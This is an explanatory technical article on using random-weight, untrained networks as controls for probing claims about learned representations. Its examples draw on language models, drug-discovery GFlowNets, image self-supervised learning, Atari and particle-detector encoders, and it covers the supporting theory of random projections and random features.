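# Random-weight and untrained-network baselines as controls for representation claims

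## What a random-weight control is and what it tests

A random-weight control tests claims about what a neural network has learned. A common claim of this kind is that a network, while learning its task, has formed a useful internal representation of its subject, such as grammar or chemistry. A researcher who gets a good result from a trained network runs the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. If the untrained network does about as well, the result is poor evidence that training mattered.

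### Encoders, representations and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest case, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sums. The network's architecture is the number and width of its layers and the connections between them. Software draws the weights at random before training begins, a step called initialization. Training then changes them gradually until the network does well on its task. A step-0 checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from before the first training step.

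The encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called the input's representation. Researchers often freeze a trained encoder's weights and fit a small model on the representations it produces. This is called transfer when the goal is to solve a new task, and probing when the goal is to find out what the representations contain. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property of the input from its representation.

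In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method for language models and described the parts a score depends on. A model trained on one dataset turns a sentence into a representation at some layer. A probe trained on a second dataset maps that representation to a property, such as a word's part of speech. Changing the model, the probe or either dataset can change the score. Belinkov therefore argued that whether a score such as 87.8 is high or low depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have proposed several comparisons.

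### Where a probe score comes from

A probe score has three possible sources. The property may already be easy to decode from the input. The architecture may make it easy to decode without any training. For example, pooling over all the atoms of a molecule leaves a rough record of its composition. Or training may have changed the weights so that a simple probe can decode a property it could not decode before.

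Arithmetic is a clean test case because the right answers are known. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number *n* and turns an odd one into 3*n* + 1. The network takes the digits of *n* as input and outputs the digits of the result. In base 8, the remainder of *n* after division by 8 is its last digit. A linear probe recovers such remainders as accurately from a random encoder, or from the digits themselves, as from a trained encoder. The leading digit of the result, however, depends on several input digits at once. A linear classifier can identify it from the trained encoder after a few hundred labelled examples, but does worse on the random encoder at every number of examples in the study.

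The gap also depends on the readout and on how much data the readout gets. Gomezjurado Gonzalez put a new decoder, which is far more powerful than a linear probe, on top of each frozen encoder. With 1,000 training integers, the decoder reached 96% accuracy on the trained encoder and 27% on the random one. With 50,000, it reached the same final accuracy on both. Given enough examples, the decoder could learn the task from the random encoder's output.

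The training increment puts a number on the part that training accounts for. It is the trained network's score minus the mean score of its untrained copies:

training increment = *s*(trained) − [*s*(untrained 1) + … + *s*(untrained *K*)] / *K*

Each untrained copy is one draw of random weights, and averaging over *K* draws reduces the effect of any draw that scores unusually high or low. The increment is negative when training has made a property harder for the probe to read. Separating the input's contribution from the architecture's also requires the probe's score on the raw input, because an untrained copy benefits from both. Even then the separation is only approximate, because the input and the representation usually differ in size, which gives the probe more room to fit one than the other.

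### Other baselines and what they hold fixed

Papers use several comparisons that are easy to confuse with a random-weight control. Each keeps some parts of the experiment and replaces others.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | The list of possible answers | Everything else, by random guessing |
| Majority class | The answers and how often each occurs | The input and the network, by always giving the commonest answer |
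| Raw-input baseline | The data, the labels and the type of probe | The network: the probe works on the input or on simple handcrafted features of it |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the type of probe | The true labels, by random ones |
| Random-weight control | The data, the labels, the type of probe and the architecture | The trained weights, by random ones |
| From-scratch baseline | The architecture and the task | Earlier training: the network starts from random weights and then trains in full on the task |

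Shuffled-label controls are the ones most often confused with random-weight controls, since both add randomness to a probing experiment. The best-known version is in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On representations from the language model ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on part-of-speech labelling and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the first could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing words.

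Selectivity tests the probe. The trained weights stay fixed throughout, so selectivity cannot show what training contributed, and Hewitt and Liang call it complementary to baselines that use random representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That may well be true, but an untrained network's representation can also encode a property.

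*Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models during pretraining, reports a case where a shuffled-label control and a random-weight control gave different results. On its three families of numeric tasks, probes fitted to shuffled labels scored below 0.56, close to the chance level of 0.5, so the probes were not just memorizing noise. But a probe on the untrained step-0 checkpoint already scored 0.86 to 0.89, probably because it had learned a value for each number from its token, and the same numbers appeared in both the fitting and the test data. The study therefore does not count its numeric scores as evidence that the model encodes the comparison between two numbers.

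The from-scratch baseline also starts from random weights, but it is then trained, so comparing a model with it can give a different result from comparing the model with a random-weight control. In the Collatz experiment with 1,000 integers, the decoder on a frozen random encoder did worse than a model trained from scratch on the same integers. A paper that reports only an improvement over from-scratch training shows that earlier training helped with the task, but not how much a probe could decode before any training.

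### A worked example from drug discovery

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns a policy for building objects step by step, with the aim of proposing many different high-reward objects. One such model, SynFlowNet, assembles molecules from purchasable starting materials using documented chemical reactions. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) examines what chemistry a trained SynFlowNet policy represents internally. The policy's training reward was drug-likeness, a standard score computed from several properties of a molecule.

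The researchers took the policy's frozen representations of 32,054 molecules, each a vector of 256 numbers, and fitted linear probes for eleven chemical properties. The probe for drug-likeness reached an *R*² of 0.586 and the one for molecular size reached 0.996, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the classification probes fell to chance. On their own, these results would have supported the familiar claim that a model has learned the concepts chemists use.

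The raw-input baseline gave the first reason for doubt. The same kind of probe, applied to fingerprints and simple counts of a molecule's parts without a neural network, scored 0.61 for drug-likeness, slightly better than the trained policy. The order reversed on a harder test, in which no test molecule shared its core framework with a training molecule. The baseline's score fell to 0.568 while the network's barely changed, leaving the network ahead by 0.019. Taken alone, that lead could be mistaken for weak evidence that the network had learned some chemistry.

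A S and colleagues then built the identical architecture, left it at random initialization and repeated the probes on the original random split of the data. The untrained network scored 0.581 for drug-likeness, and training added 0.005. Across all eleven properties, the largest gain from training was 0.036, and the untrained network scored slightly higher on molecular size. The control needs only the architecture, so they could run it even though the trained policy's weights no longer existed.

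The trained policy can generate high-reward molecules that a chemist could synthesize, and the untrained one cannot. The researchers conclude that their probes are "insensitive to what training accomplished", not that training accomplished nothing. A linear probe for molecular weight or drug-likeness is the wrong tool for finding whatever the policy learned about choosing the next reaction.

The paper acknowledges two gaps in its evidence. First, the researchers used only one draw of random weights, so the spread of ±0.016 around the untrained score comes from different data splits, not different initializations. Second, they did not run the untrained network on the harder split, where the trained network had a small lead over the fingerprints. More draws would probably not make a gap of 0.005 meaningful. The lead on the harder split is less settled, though the researchers advise against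 attributing it to learning.

### The dead salmon

Testing a method on a subject that cannot have the property in question has a famous precedent in brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then ran a standard analysis, which applies a separate statistical test to each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume). At a threshold of *p* < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels counted as active, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. With that many tests, chance alone should produce about eight. After they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at lenient thresholds.

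In the journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 74% of fMRI papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made such a correction, as had 9 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks, with a randomly weighted network in place of the fish. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical inference from limited data, and so should report its uncertainty and test it against a null model. A null model here is a network built to lack the claimed property while keeping everything else that could produce the score. The paper considers outperforming a randomized network a minimal requirement, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well.

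The analogy is imperfect in a way that matters for probes. The salmon's brain contained no signal, and a correction for multiple tests made the false result disappear. An untrained network does carry information, because it passes on a scrambled version of its input. A probe can use that information to score far above chance, and no statistical correction will remove the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that effects like this, which are large against chance but small or absent against a randomized network, are the harder cases. A comparison with chance mixes what the network computed with what was already in the input, so the paper's quantity of interest is the trained model's increment over the randomized one.

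### Two claims that one score can seem to support

A probe score from a trained network shows how well the probe can read information out of the network's representation. Without an untrained network for comparison, the score provides hardly any evidence about whether training put that information there.

The first claim is weaker than it sounds. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions have leaked into training data, repeats a point from the earlier probing literature that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. An encoder that loses no information therefore "contains" every such property, whether or not it has been trained, but encoders differ in how complex a probe must be to recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly distinguishes whether information is present, whether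 a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. Training can make a property linearly decodable when it was already present in a more complex form, and "training put it there" usually means only this.

When trained and untrained networks tie, the first claim still holds, because drug-likeness can be partly read from SynFlowNet's representations. The second claim loses its support but isn't disproved, since another probe, or a property that depends on more of the input, might still reveal a difference. If the trained network clearly outperforms untrained ones across several draws of random weights, the result supports the second claim for that property and that probe.

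Neither result shows whether the network uses the information to produce its output. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing because researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the probe can pick up a property that the model doesn't use in its predictions.

A paper's purpose determines which of the two claims it needs. A chemist who wants ready-made features for predicting drug-likeness can accept a tie between trained and untrained weights, and should worry more about whether fingerprints that take little compute predict it as well. A paper that claims a model learned chemistry needs to show that the trained weights outperform the untrained ones.

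## Why a network with random weights can keep useful information

An untrained network scrambles its input, and the mathematics of random maps explains when a probe can still use the result. The simplest random map is random projection, in which one layer of random weights outputs plain weighted sums of the input.

### Random projection and distances

When a random projection outputs fewer numbers than it receives, it loses some information, but it roughly keeps the distances between points. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise. For any *n* points and a tolerance ε, there is a linear map *f* into *k* dimensions such that every pair of points *x* and *y* satisfies

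(1 − ε)‖*x* − *y*‖² ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖*x* − *y*‖²

provided that *k* is at least a constant times log(*n*)/ε². Here ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove the theorem using only basic probability. The argument is easiest to follow with normally distributed weights of mean 0 and variance 1/*k*. A matrix of these weights turns the difference between two points into *k* independent random numbers. The sum of their squares equals the original squared distance on average, and it tends to be closer to that average when *k* is larger. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, states that the chance of a relative error above *t* is at most 2exp(−*ckt*²), where *c* is a constant. A set of *n* points has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *k*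 is large enough, the chances of failure for all these pairs add up to less than 1, so at least one matrix must keep the error within *t* for every pair. With a slightly larger *k*, almost every random matrix does this.

Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, start from a version of the lemma with explicit constants: *k* ≥ 24 ln(*n*)/(3ε² − 2ε³), where *k* is the number of dimensions after projection, *n* is the number of points, and ε is the distortion. For 1,000 points and 20% distortion, that is 24 × 6.908/(0.12 − 0.016), or about 1,600 dimensions. The bound doesn't depend on how many dimensions the data started with, and a million points need only twice as many dimensions as a thousand.

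Rojo and Nguyen lowered this requirement by at least 13%, but nobody can lower it much further in general. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, showed that for some sets of points, every map, linear or not, needs on the order of log(*n*)/ε² dimensions. This holds for nearly the full range of useful tolerances. Jain closed most of the remaining gap by constructing a linear map that needs only about log(2 + ε²*n*)/ε² dimensions. That map depends on the data, but an untrained network's weights do not, so the older bound is the relevant one for a control.

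Many real representations are much narrower than the bound requires. The SynFlowNet policy described above represented 32,054 molecules with 256 numbers each. For a plain random projection of that size, the explicit formula allows a distortion of about 90% for the worst pair, which is a very weak guarantee. For a typical pair, however, the squared distance changes by about √(2/256), or 9%, and a probe fitted to the whole dataset probably depends more on typical pairs than on the worst one.

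Distances affect a linear probe through the margin, the width of the gap between two classes. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) uses the lemma to show that if a linear classifier separates two classes with a wide margin, another linear classifier can nearly separate them after random projection. The number of dimensions needed grows with the square of 1/margin and the logarithm of 1/η, where η is the extra error allowed, but not with the number of points.

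Random projection alone can't explain why a linear probe on an untrained network sometimes does better than one on the raw input. The projection computes weighted sums of the inputs, and the probe takes a weighted sum of those, which is still a weighted sum of the inputs. The probe therefore can't represent anything that a linear probe on the raw input could not. To do better, the network needs a nonlinear function between its layers.

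### More dimensions make classes easier to separate

In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, counted the ways in which a flat boundary can split a set of points into two classes. Suppose *N* points lie in *D* dimensions without any special alignment, and the boundary passes through the origin. The number of labellings that such a boundary can separate is

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *D* − 1)]

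where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. Twenty points have about a million possible labellings. In 5 dimensions a flat boundary can separate fewer than 1% of them. In 10 dimensions it can separate exactly half, and in 20 dimensions all of them.

A map into more dimensions therefore makes it more likely that a linear probe can separate the classes. The map has to be nonlinear, because a linear one would leave the points in a subspace with as many dimensions as the original space. Cover's count excludes points aligned in this way.

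The standard small example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No straight line separates the two classes. In the network below, the inputs *a* and *b* feed into two ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The weights stand for one random draw.

| *a*, *b* | XOR | max(0, 0.8*a* − 0.5*b*) | max(0, 0.9*b* − 0.6*a*) | Sum of the two units |
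|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A linear readout that adds the two outputs and compares the sum with 0.7 computes XOR, even though the units are untrained. Some draws of the weights fail. For example, if all four weights are positive, both units output plain weighted sums at all four points, so the readout can do no better than it would on the raw inputs. Such failures become rare with about ten units.

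Cover's count also implies that a probe with as many dimensions as examples can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so only its accuracy on held-out data is informative. Good accuracy on held-out data requires the random map to place similar inputs near each other.

### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, worked out what kind of similarity a random map preserves. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel methods make predictions from the similarities between a new input and the training examples, which becomes slow when there are many examples. Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with a random feature map and a linear readout.

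The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2), is the most familiar case. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The map draws *D* random vectors ω₁, …, ω_*D* from a standard normal distribution and computes

*z*(*x*) = (1/√*D*) [cos(ω₁·*x*), …, cos(ω_*D*·*x*), sin(ω₁·*x*), …, sin(ω_*D*·*x*)]

The dot product of *z*(*x*) and *z*(*y*) is the average of cos(ω_*j*·(*x* − *y*)) over the *D* random vectors. The expected value of each cosine equals the kernel. Drawing the vectors from other distributions gives other kernels.

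Because the result is an average of *D* independent terms, its typical error shrinks as 1/√*D*, so halving the error takes four times as many random vectors. For a given pair of inputs, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−*D*ε²/2). With 1,000 random vectors, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 1.3%.

A linear readout on random Fourier features worked well on some datasets. On Adult, which has 32,000 records, its error rate was 14.9%, against 15.1% for an exact kernel method, and training took nine seconds instead of seven minutes. But on Forest Cover, which has 522,000 records, its error rate was 11.6%, against 2.2% for the exact method, even with *D* = 5,000. A different random map, which records the cell of a randomly placed grid that each input falls into, matched the exact method on Forest Cover. Rahimi and Recht attribute the difference to the fact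 that the grid preserves local neighbourhoods, which suits tasks that depend on memorizing many examples.

An untrained network also acts as a random feature map for a linear probe. A wide network approximates a kernel that depends on its architecture and weight distribution. The Forest Cover result shows that the form of the map can matter a great deal even when all its parameters are random.

### What the architecture adds

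A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and this architecture helps a great deal in keeping useful information even when the weights are random. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, analysed a network that applies a filter, squares the responses and sums neighbouring ones (pooling). They asked which image patch of a fixed overall strength produces the largest pooled response.

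Saxe and colleagues proved that even a random filter responds most to a regular wave pattern, at whichever frequency is strongest in the filter. Convolution multiplies each frequency component of the image by the corresponding component of the filter. The pooled response adds up the squares of these products, so it is largest when all of the patch's energy is at the filter's strongest frequency. The position of the wave's peaks makes no difference. The unit is therefore selective for frequency and insensitive to small shifts, two properties that engineers had long built into object-recognition systems by hand. The result is exact only if the filter wraps around the edges of the patch. For ordinary convolution, the wave is nearly optimal, and the gap shrinks as the patch gets larger.

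Saxe and colleagues then tested 11 architectures on grayscale versions of two image datasets, NORB (photographs of toys) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). Random convolutional networks beat random networks that used a different filter at each location by 3.8 percentage points on NORB and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier scored 28.2% on raw pixels, 53.2% on features from the best random convolutional network and 59.5% on features from the best trained one. The best random network therefore achieved about four-fifths of the best trained network's improvement over raw pixels. The non-convolutional random networks also clearly beat raw pixels, so much of the improvement probably came from the extra nonlinear features rather than from convolution.

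Architecture sometimes mattered more than training, and many trained networks did worse than random ones with better filter and pooling sizes. On the full NORB dataset, a random network reached 95.2% accuracy, close to the 96.1% of a trained network with a similar design. The comparison somewhat favours the random network because it had 48 sets of filters, while the trained one had 16.

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, have a memory before training. Herbert Jaeger's echo state networks, introduced in 2001, make deliberate use of it by keeping random recurrent weights fixed and training only a linear readout. The state at time *t* is

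*h*ₜ = tanh(*W h*ₜ₋₁ + *U x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is the current input, *W* and *U* are random matrices, and tanh keeps the values between −1 and 1. Suppose *W* shrinks the previous state by a factor of 0.9 at each step. Ignoring tanh, an input from 10 steps ago still has 35% of its original weight, and one from 50 steps ago has 0.5%. The readout can therefore use recent history, and the influence of the starting state fades. If *W* is too large, the network can amplify its own past activity until the starting state matters as much as the input.

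Transformers have another route by which information can survive. Each layer adds its output to what it received, an arrangement called a residual connection. After *L* layers, the vector at a word's position is

*h*_*L* = *h*₀ + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*_*L*

where *h*₀ is the embedding, the vector that stands for the word at the input, and each *f* is the output of one layer. The embedding is still a term in the sum however random the layers are. Suppose 12 random layers each add a vector as long as the embedding and unrelated to it. The cosine similarity between the result and the embedding is then about 1/√13, or 0.28. Two unrelated vectors of 768 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in either direction, so the word remains easy to identify. (The toy model of superposition, an account of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, relies on the same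 near-perpendicularity.) With smaller random weights, the layers add less and the embedding survives better still.

For graph networks, the usual explanation is that they resemble the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which tells graphs apart by repeatedly relabelling each node according to its neighbours.

### What random features cannot learn efficiently

With enough random features, a linear readout can approximate almost any function, but the number needed can be very large. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, studied *d*-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If the number of random features is between *d*^ℓ and *d*^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, the model effectively fits a polynomial of degree ℓ. With 100 input dimensions, fewer than 10,000 features capture only the linear part of a function. Capturing products of two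 inputs takes more than 10,000 features, and products of three take more than a million.

The same thresholds apply to the number of labelled examples when the number of features is unlimited. The theorem describes the limit of large *d*, so these figures are rough. Real images and sentences vary in far fewer directions than their raw size suggests, which should make them easier to learn from.

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, found a stronger limit on random features, even when the target is a single ReLU unit with normally distributed inputs. The result covers random features from a network of any depth and architecture, as long as its weights don't depend on the target. For some choice of target unit, a readout can reach a small squared error only if the number of features or the size of the readout weights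 grows exponentially with the input dimension *d*. Ordinary gradient training can learn single ReLU units easily.

Their proof uses a wave that oscillates along one direction of the input space. In high dimensions there are so many directions that any feature chosen in advance is almost uncorrelated with a wave along a randomly chosen one. Unless a set of features is exponentially large, it must therefore fail to approximate the wave in some direction. The wave is a sum of a moderate number of ReLU units, so the features must also fail to approximate at least one of those units. That unit can be very steep, with a weight vector of length *d*³. Gentler functions may be much easier to approximate, and Yehudai and Shamir also proved that random features can learn low-degree polynomials.

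Kamath and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that the number of features must be exponential however large the readout weights are. They gave a cleaner example with parity, which is whether a chosen subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. The XOR example above, where two random units were enough, is the parity of two bits. A random map that must work for every parity of 20 bits needs more than 800,000 features to keep the average loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for always answering zero. Gradient training also struggles with parities of many bits, so this example shows the limits of random features but is weaker evidence for the benefits of training.

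These bounds are for squared error, but most probes are classifiers, which researchers usually judge by accuracy. Kamath and colleagues showed that an equally strong bound for classification error would resolve a long-standing open problem about the size of circuits, which suggests that no one will prove such a bound soon. The theory therefore doesn't rule out good classification accuracy from an untrained network of moderate size, even on a complicated property.

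### Signal loss in deep random networks

Depth can also weaken an untrained network by shrinking its activations. In a wide ReLU network without residual connections, each layer multiplies the average squared activation by half the total variance of the weights entering a unit. If that variance is 1, the average squared activation halves at every layer and falls about a million-fold in 20 layers. Setting the variance to 2, a common choice, keeps it constant. Researchers can also undo the shrinkage by rescaling the representation before fitting a probe.

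Rescaling does not solve a second problem, which is that random ReLU layers make all inputs look more alike. If two inputs have cosine similarity *c*, then after one wide random layer with no added constants their similarity is

[√(1 − *c*²) + *c*(π − arccos *c*)]/π

The similarity between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. The differences between inputs remain, but they make up a shrinking part of the representation, and a probe needs larger weights or more data to use them. Residual connections slow this rise in similarity because they keep adding the earlier representation back in.

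### Where untrained networks should do well

Untrained networks should score closest to trained ones when the labels depend on local or low-level features, such as the texture of an image patch, the identity of a word or the composition of a molecule. The gap should widen when a label depends on many parts of the input at once, as it did for the leading digit in the Collatz experiment. A researcher could test this more directly by choosing yes-or-no features that both networks encode well, then probing for the parity of two of them, then three, and so on. The untrained network's score should fall sooner if the trained network's task required such combinations.

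A large probe or a large number of labels should narrow the gap, because the probe can then learn more of the task itself. In the Collatz experiment, the gap closed once the powerful decoder had enough examples. Scores at several training-set sizes are therefore more informative than one score at the largest size. Widening the untrained network should also raise its score if a shortage of random features is limiting it.

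Some controls randomize a language model's layers but keep its trained embeddings. Untrained layers should do especially well in this setup, because residual connections carry information from the embeddings to the probe. Randomizing the embeddings as well should lower the score most on words missing from the probe's training data. For words that do appear there, random embeddings may still be enough, because the probe can memorize an answer for each word.

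Another test is to compare scores across layers. An untrained network's score should drop steadily from layer to layer without residual connections, and slowly or hardly at all with them. If a trained network's score peaks in its middle layers, the untrained network's score at each layer will show whether the peak was there before training.

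## Untrained rows in image and self-supervised learning benchmarks

Self-supervised learning trains a network without human labels, on a task whose answers are already in the data, such as restoring the colours of a photograph. Researchers care less about that task than about the representation the network forms while learning it. In computer vision, they often judge the representation with the linear-evaluation protocol, and their results tables have often included a row for an untrained network.

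### The linear-evaluation protocol

In this protocol, researchers first train an encoder on images without labels. They then freeze it, use labels to fit a linear classifier on its representations, and report the classifier's accuracy on held-out images. The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

A row labelled "random", "Gaussian" or "random initialization" is normally a random-weight control, in which researchers skip pretraining and fit the linear classifier on an untrained encoder. By comparison, random guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet.

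The untrained row is a fair control only if the trained and untrained encoders get the same readout, and readouts vary between papers. Many methods attach a small network, called a projection head, to the encoder during the first stage. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) takes the representation from just before this head. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) averages the encoder's features over all positions in the image, which discards most of the information about where things are.

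### From Caltech-101 to ImageNet

Random filters did almost as well as trained ones in an early result on Caltech-101, a set of about 9,000 photographs of 101 kinds of object. *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2009) tested a network with two stages of filtering and pooling. With random filters and a trained classifier on top, the network reached almost 63% accuracy. The paper's best system, whose filters were trained first without labels and then with them, reached just over 65%. The random filters did this well only with the right nonlinear functions and pooling, and Saxe and colleagues later explained why. The usual training set also had only 30 images per class, which is little data for learning better filters.

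Random-weight networks scored much lower on ImageNet. *Split-Brain Autoencoders* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) fitted a separate linear classifier on each of the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network. It resized every layer's features to about 9,000 numbers so that each classifier had a similar number of inputs. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) reprinted these results and added results for its own method, DeepCluster. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

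| How the encoder was trained | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Autoencoder: reproduce the input | 12.9 | 20.1 | 18.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 |
| Context encoder: fill in missing regions | 14.1 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Split-brain: predict colour from lightness and the reverse | 17.7 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
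| DeepCluster: predict groups of similar images | 12.9 | 29.2 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

The random row is useful here because some trained networks barely beat it or do worse than it. The ordinary autoencoder has a negative training increment at layers 4 and 5, so learning to copy images made their classes harder to read from those layers. The context encoder's increment at layer 5 is only 1.4 points. The context encoder also did worse at every layer than an AlexNet whose starting weights were set from the statistics of sample images, using a method by Krähenbühl and colleagues. Purely random weights are therefore not the strongest baseline available without ordinary training.

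From layer 3 to layer 5, accuracy falls by 2.6 points in the split-brain network and 2.8 points in the random network, while the gain from training stays between 18.5 and 18.9 points. The late decline may therefore come from the architecture, rather than from training doing less for the later layers. The random network's decline after layer 2 also matches the theoretical prediction for a network without residual connections.

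The reprinted row is only an approximate random-weight control for DeepCluster, because DeepCluster's version of AlexNet uses a different kind of normalization and receives edge-filtered images without colour. Caron and colleagues tested random networks with both kinds of input on PASCAL VOC, a smaller set of photographs. With frozen convolutional layers, the random network scored 33.2 on colour images and 29.0 on edge-filtered ones. A matched random network would probably also score lower on ImageNet, which would make DeepCluster's gain over random weights larger than it appears in the table.

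### Using a random network as a teacher

Caron and colleagues used the random network both as a baseline and as the starting point for DeepCluster. They noted that a classifier with a hidden layer, trained on the output of the last convolutional layer of a random AlexNet, reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, over a hundred times chance. DeepCluster exploits this weak signal. It groups images by their representations, trains the network to predict each image's group, and repeats with the improved representations.

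In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) isolated the first step of such a process. Their encoder, a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network with residual connections), scored 1.4% under linear evaluation on ImageNet with random weights. They froze this network and trained a second one, without labels, on altered copies of images with random crops and changed colours. Given one copy of an image, the second network was trained to predict the frozen network's output for a different copy. It scored 18.8% under linear evaluation.

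The second network probably improved because the two copies differ in framing and colour but usually show the same object. It can predict best by keeping what the copies share. The 18.8% is the score of a trained network, so it should not be quoted as a random baseline.

The full method, BYOL, replaces the fixed random target with a slowly moving average of the weights of the network being trained, so the target improves too. This raised accuracy to 72.5% with the same number of training epochs, and to 74.3% with longer training. When the target instead copied the network at every step, accuracy was 0.3%.

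On ImageNet, a random ResNet-50 scores far below a random AlexNet. The readout probably explains part of the gap, since it uses 2,048 features averaged over the whole image for the ResNet and about 9,000 features for AlexNet. The ResNet also has many more random layers, which tend to make the features of different images similar. Neither paper separates these causes.

### Atari games

Untrained networks do much better on video games. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) built a benchmark from 22 Atari games. It took the true state of each game, including the positions of characters, the score and the clock, from the game's memory. Linear probes predicted these variables from an encoder's 256-number representation of the screen. The probes were evaluated by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

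Always predicting the most common value gave a mean F1 of 0.14, and an untrained convolutional network gave 0.44. Anand and colleagues' own method, ST-DIM, which learns by matching image patches across consecutive frames, reached 0.68. An encoder trained with the labels reached 0.82. All the encoders had the same basic architecture. Anand and colleagues call the untrained network a strong prior for Atari games and suggest that this is due to its convolutional structure.

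The average hides large differences between variables. For the score, clock and other displays, the random network reached 0.58 and ST-DIM 0.87. For the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles, the random network reached 0.19, hardly above the 0.14 from always predicting the most common value, while ST-DIM reached 0.51. A small ball changes only a few pixels, and nothing makes random filters give those pixels extra weight. In Pong, where the ball matters most, the random network reached 0.17 and ST-DIM 0.81.

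A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct the screen, had a mean of 0.40, lower than the random network's. More than half of the deficit comes from one game, Freeway, where the autoencoder scored 0.01 and the random network 0.50. Of the 22 games, the autoencoder scored higher in eleven, lower in nine and the same in two. These results suggest that reconstruction training added roughly nothing that the probes could detect, rather than that it made the representation worse.

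### Particle tracks

The largest differences between untrained networks come from nuclear physics. A time projection chamber (TPC) is a gas-filled detector that records a charged particle's path as a cloud of points, each with a position and an electric charge. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether encoders trained on one experiment's data are useful for another's. The study fitted probes on frozen encoders from two detectors and four experiments, with untrained encoders as controls and five runs per result.

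The two encoders were a convolutional ResNet with 21 million weights and a PointNet with 84,000. Both output 512 numbers per event. On a three-class task with magnesium-20 data, a linear probe reached 99.8% accuracy on the untrained PointNet and 99.99% on the trained one. Accuracy was 91.1% on the untrained ResNet and 97.8% on the trained one. Always guessing the most common class would score 54.3%.

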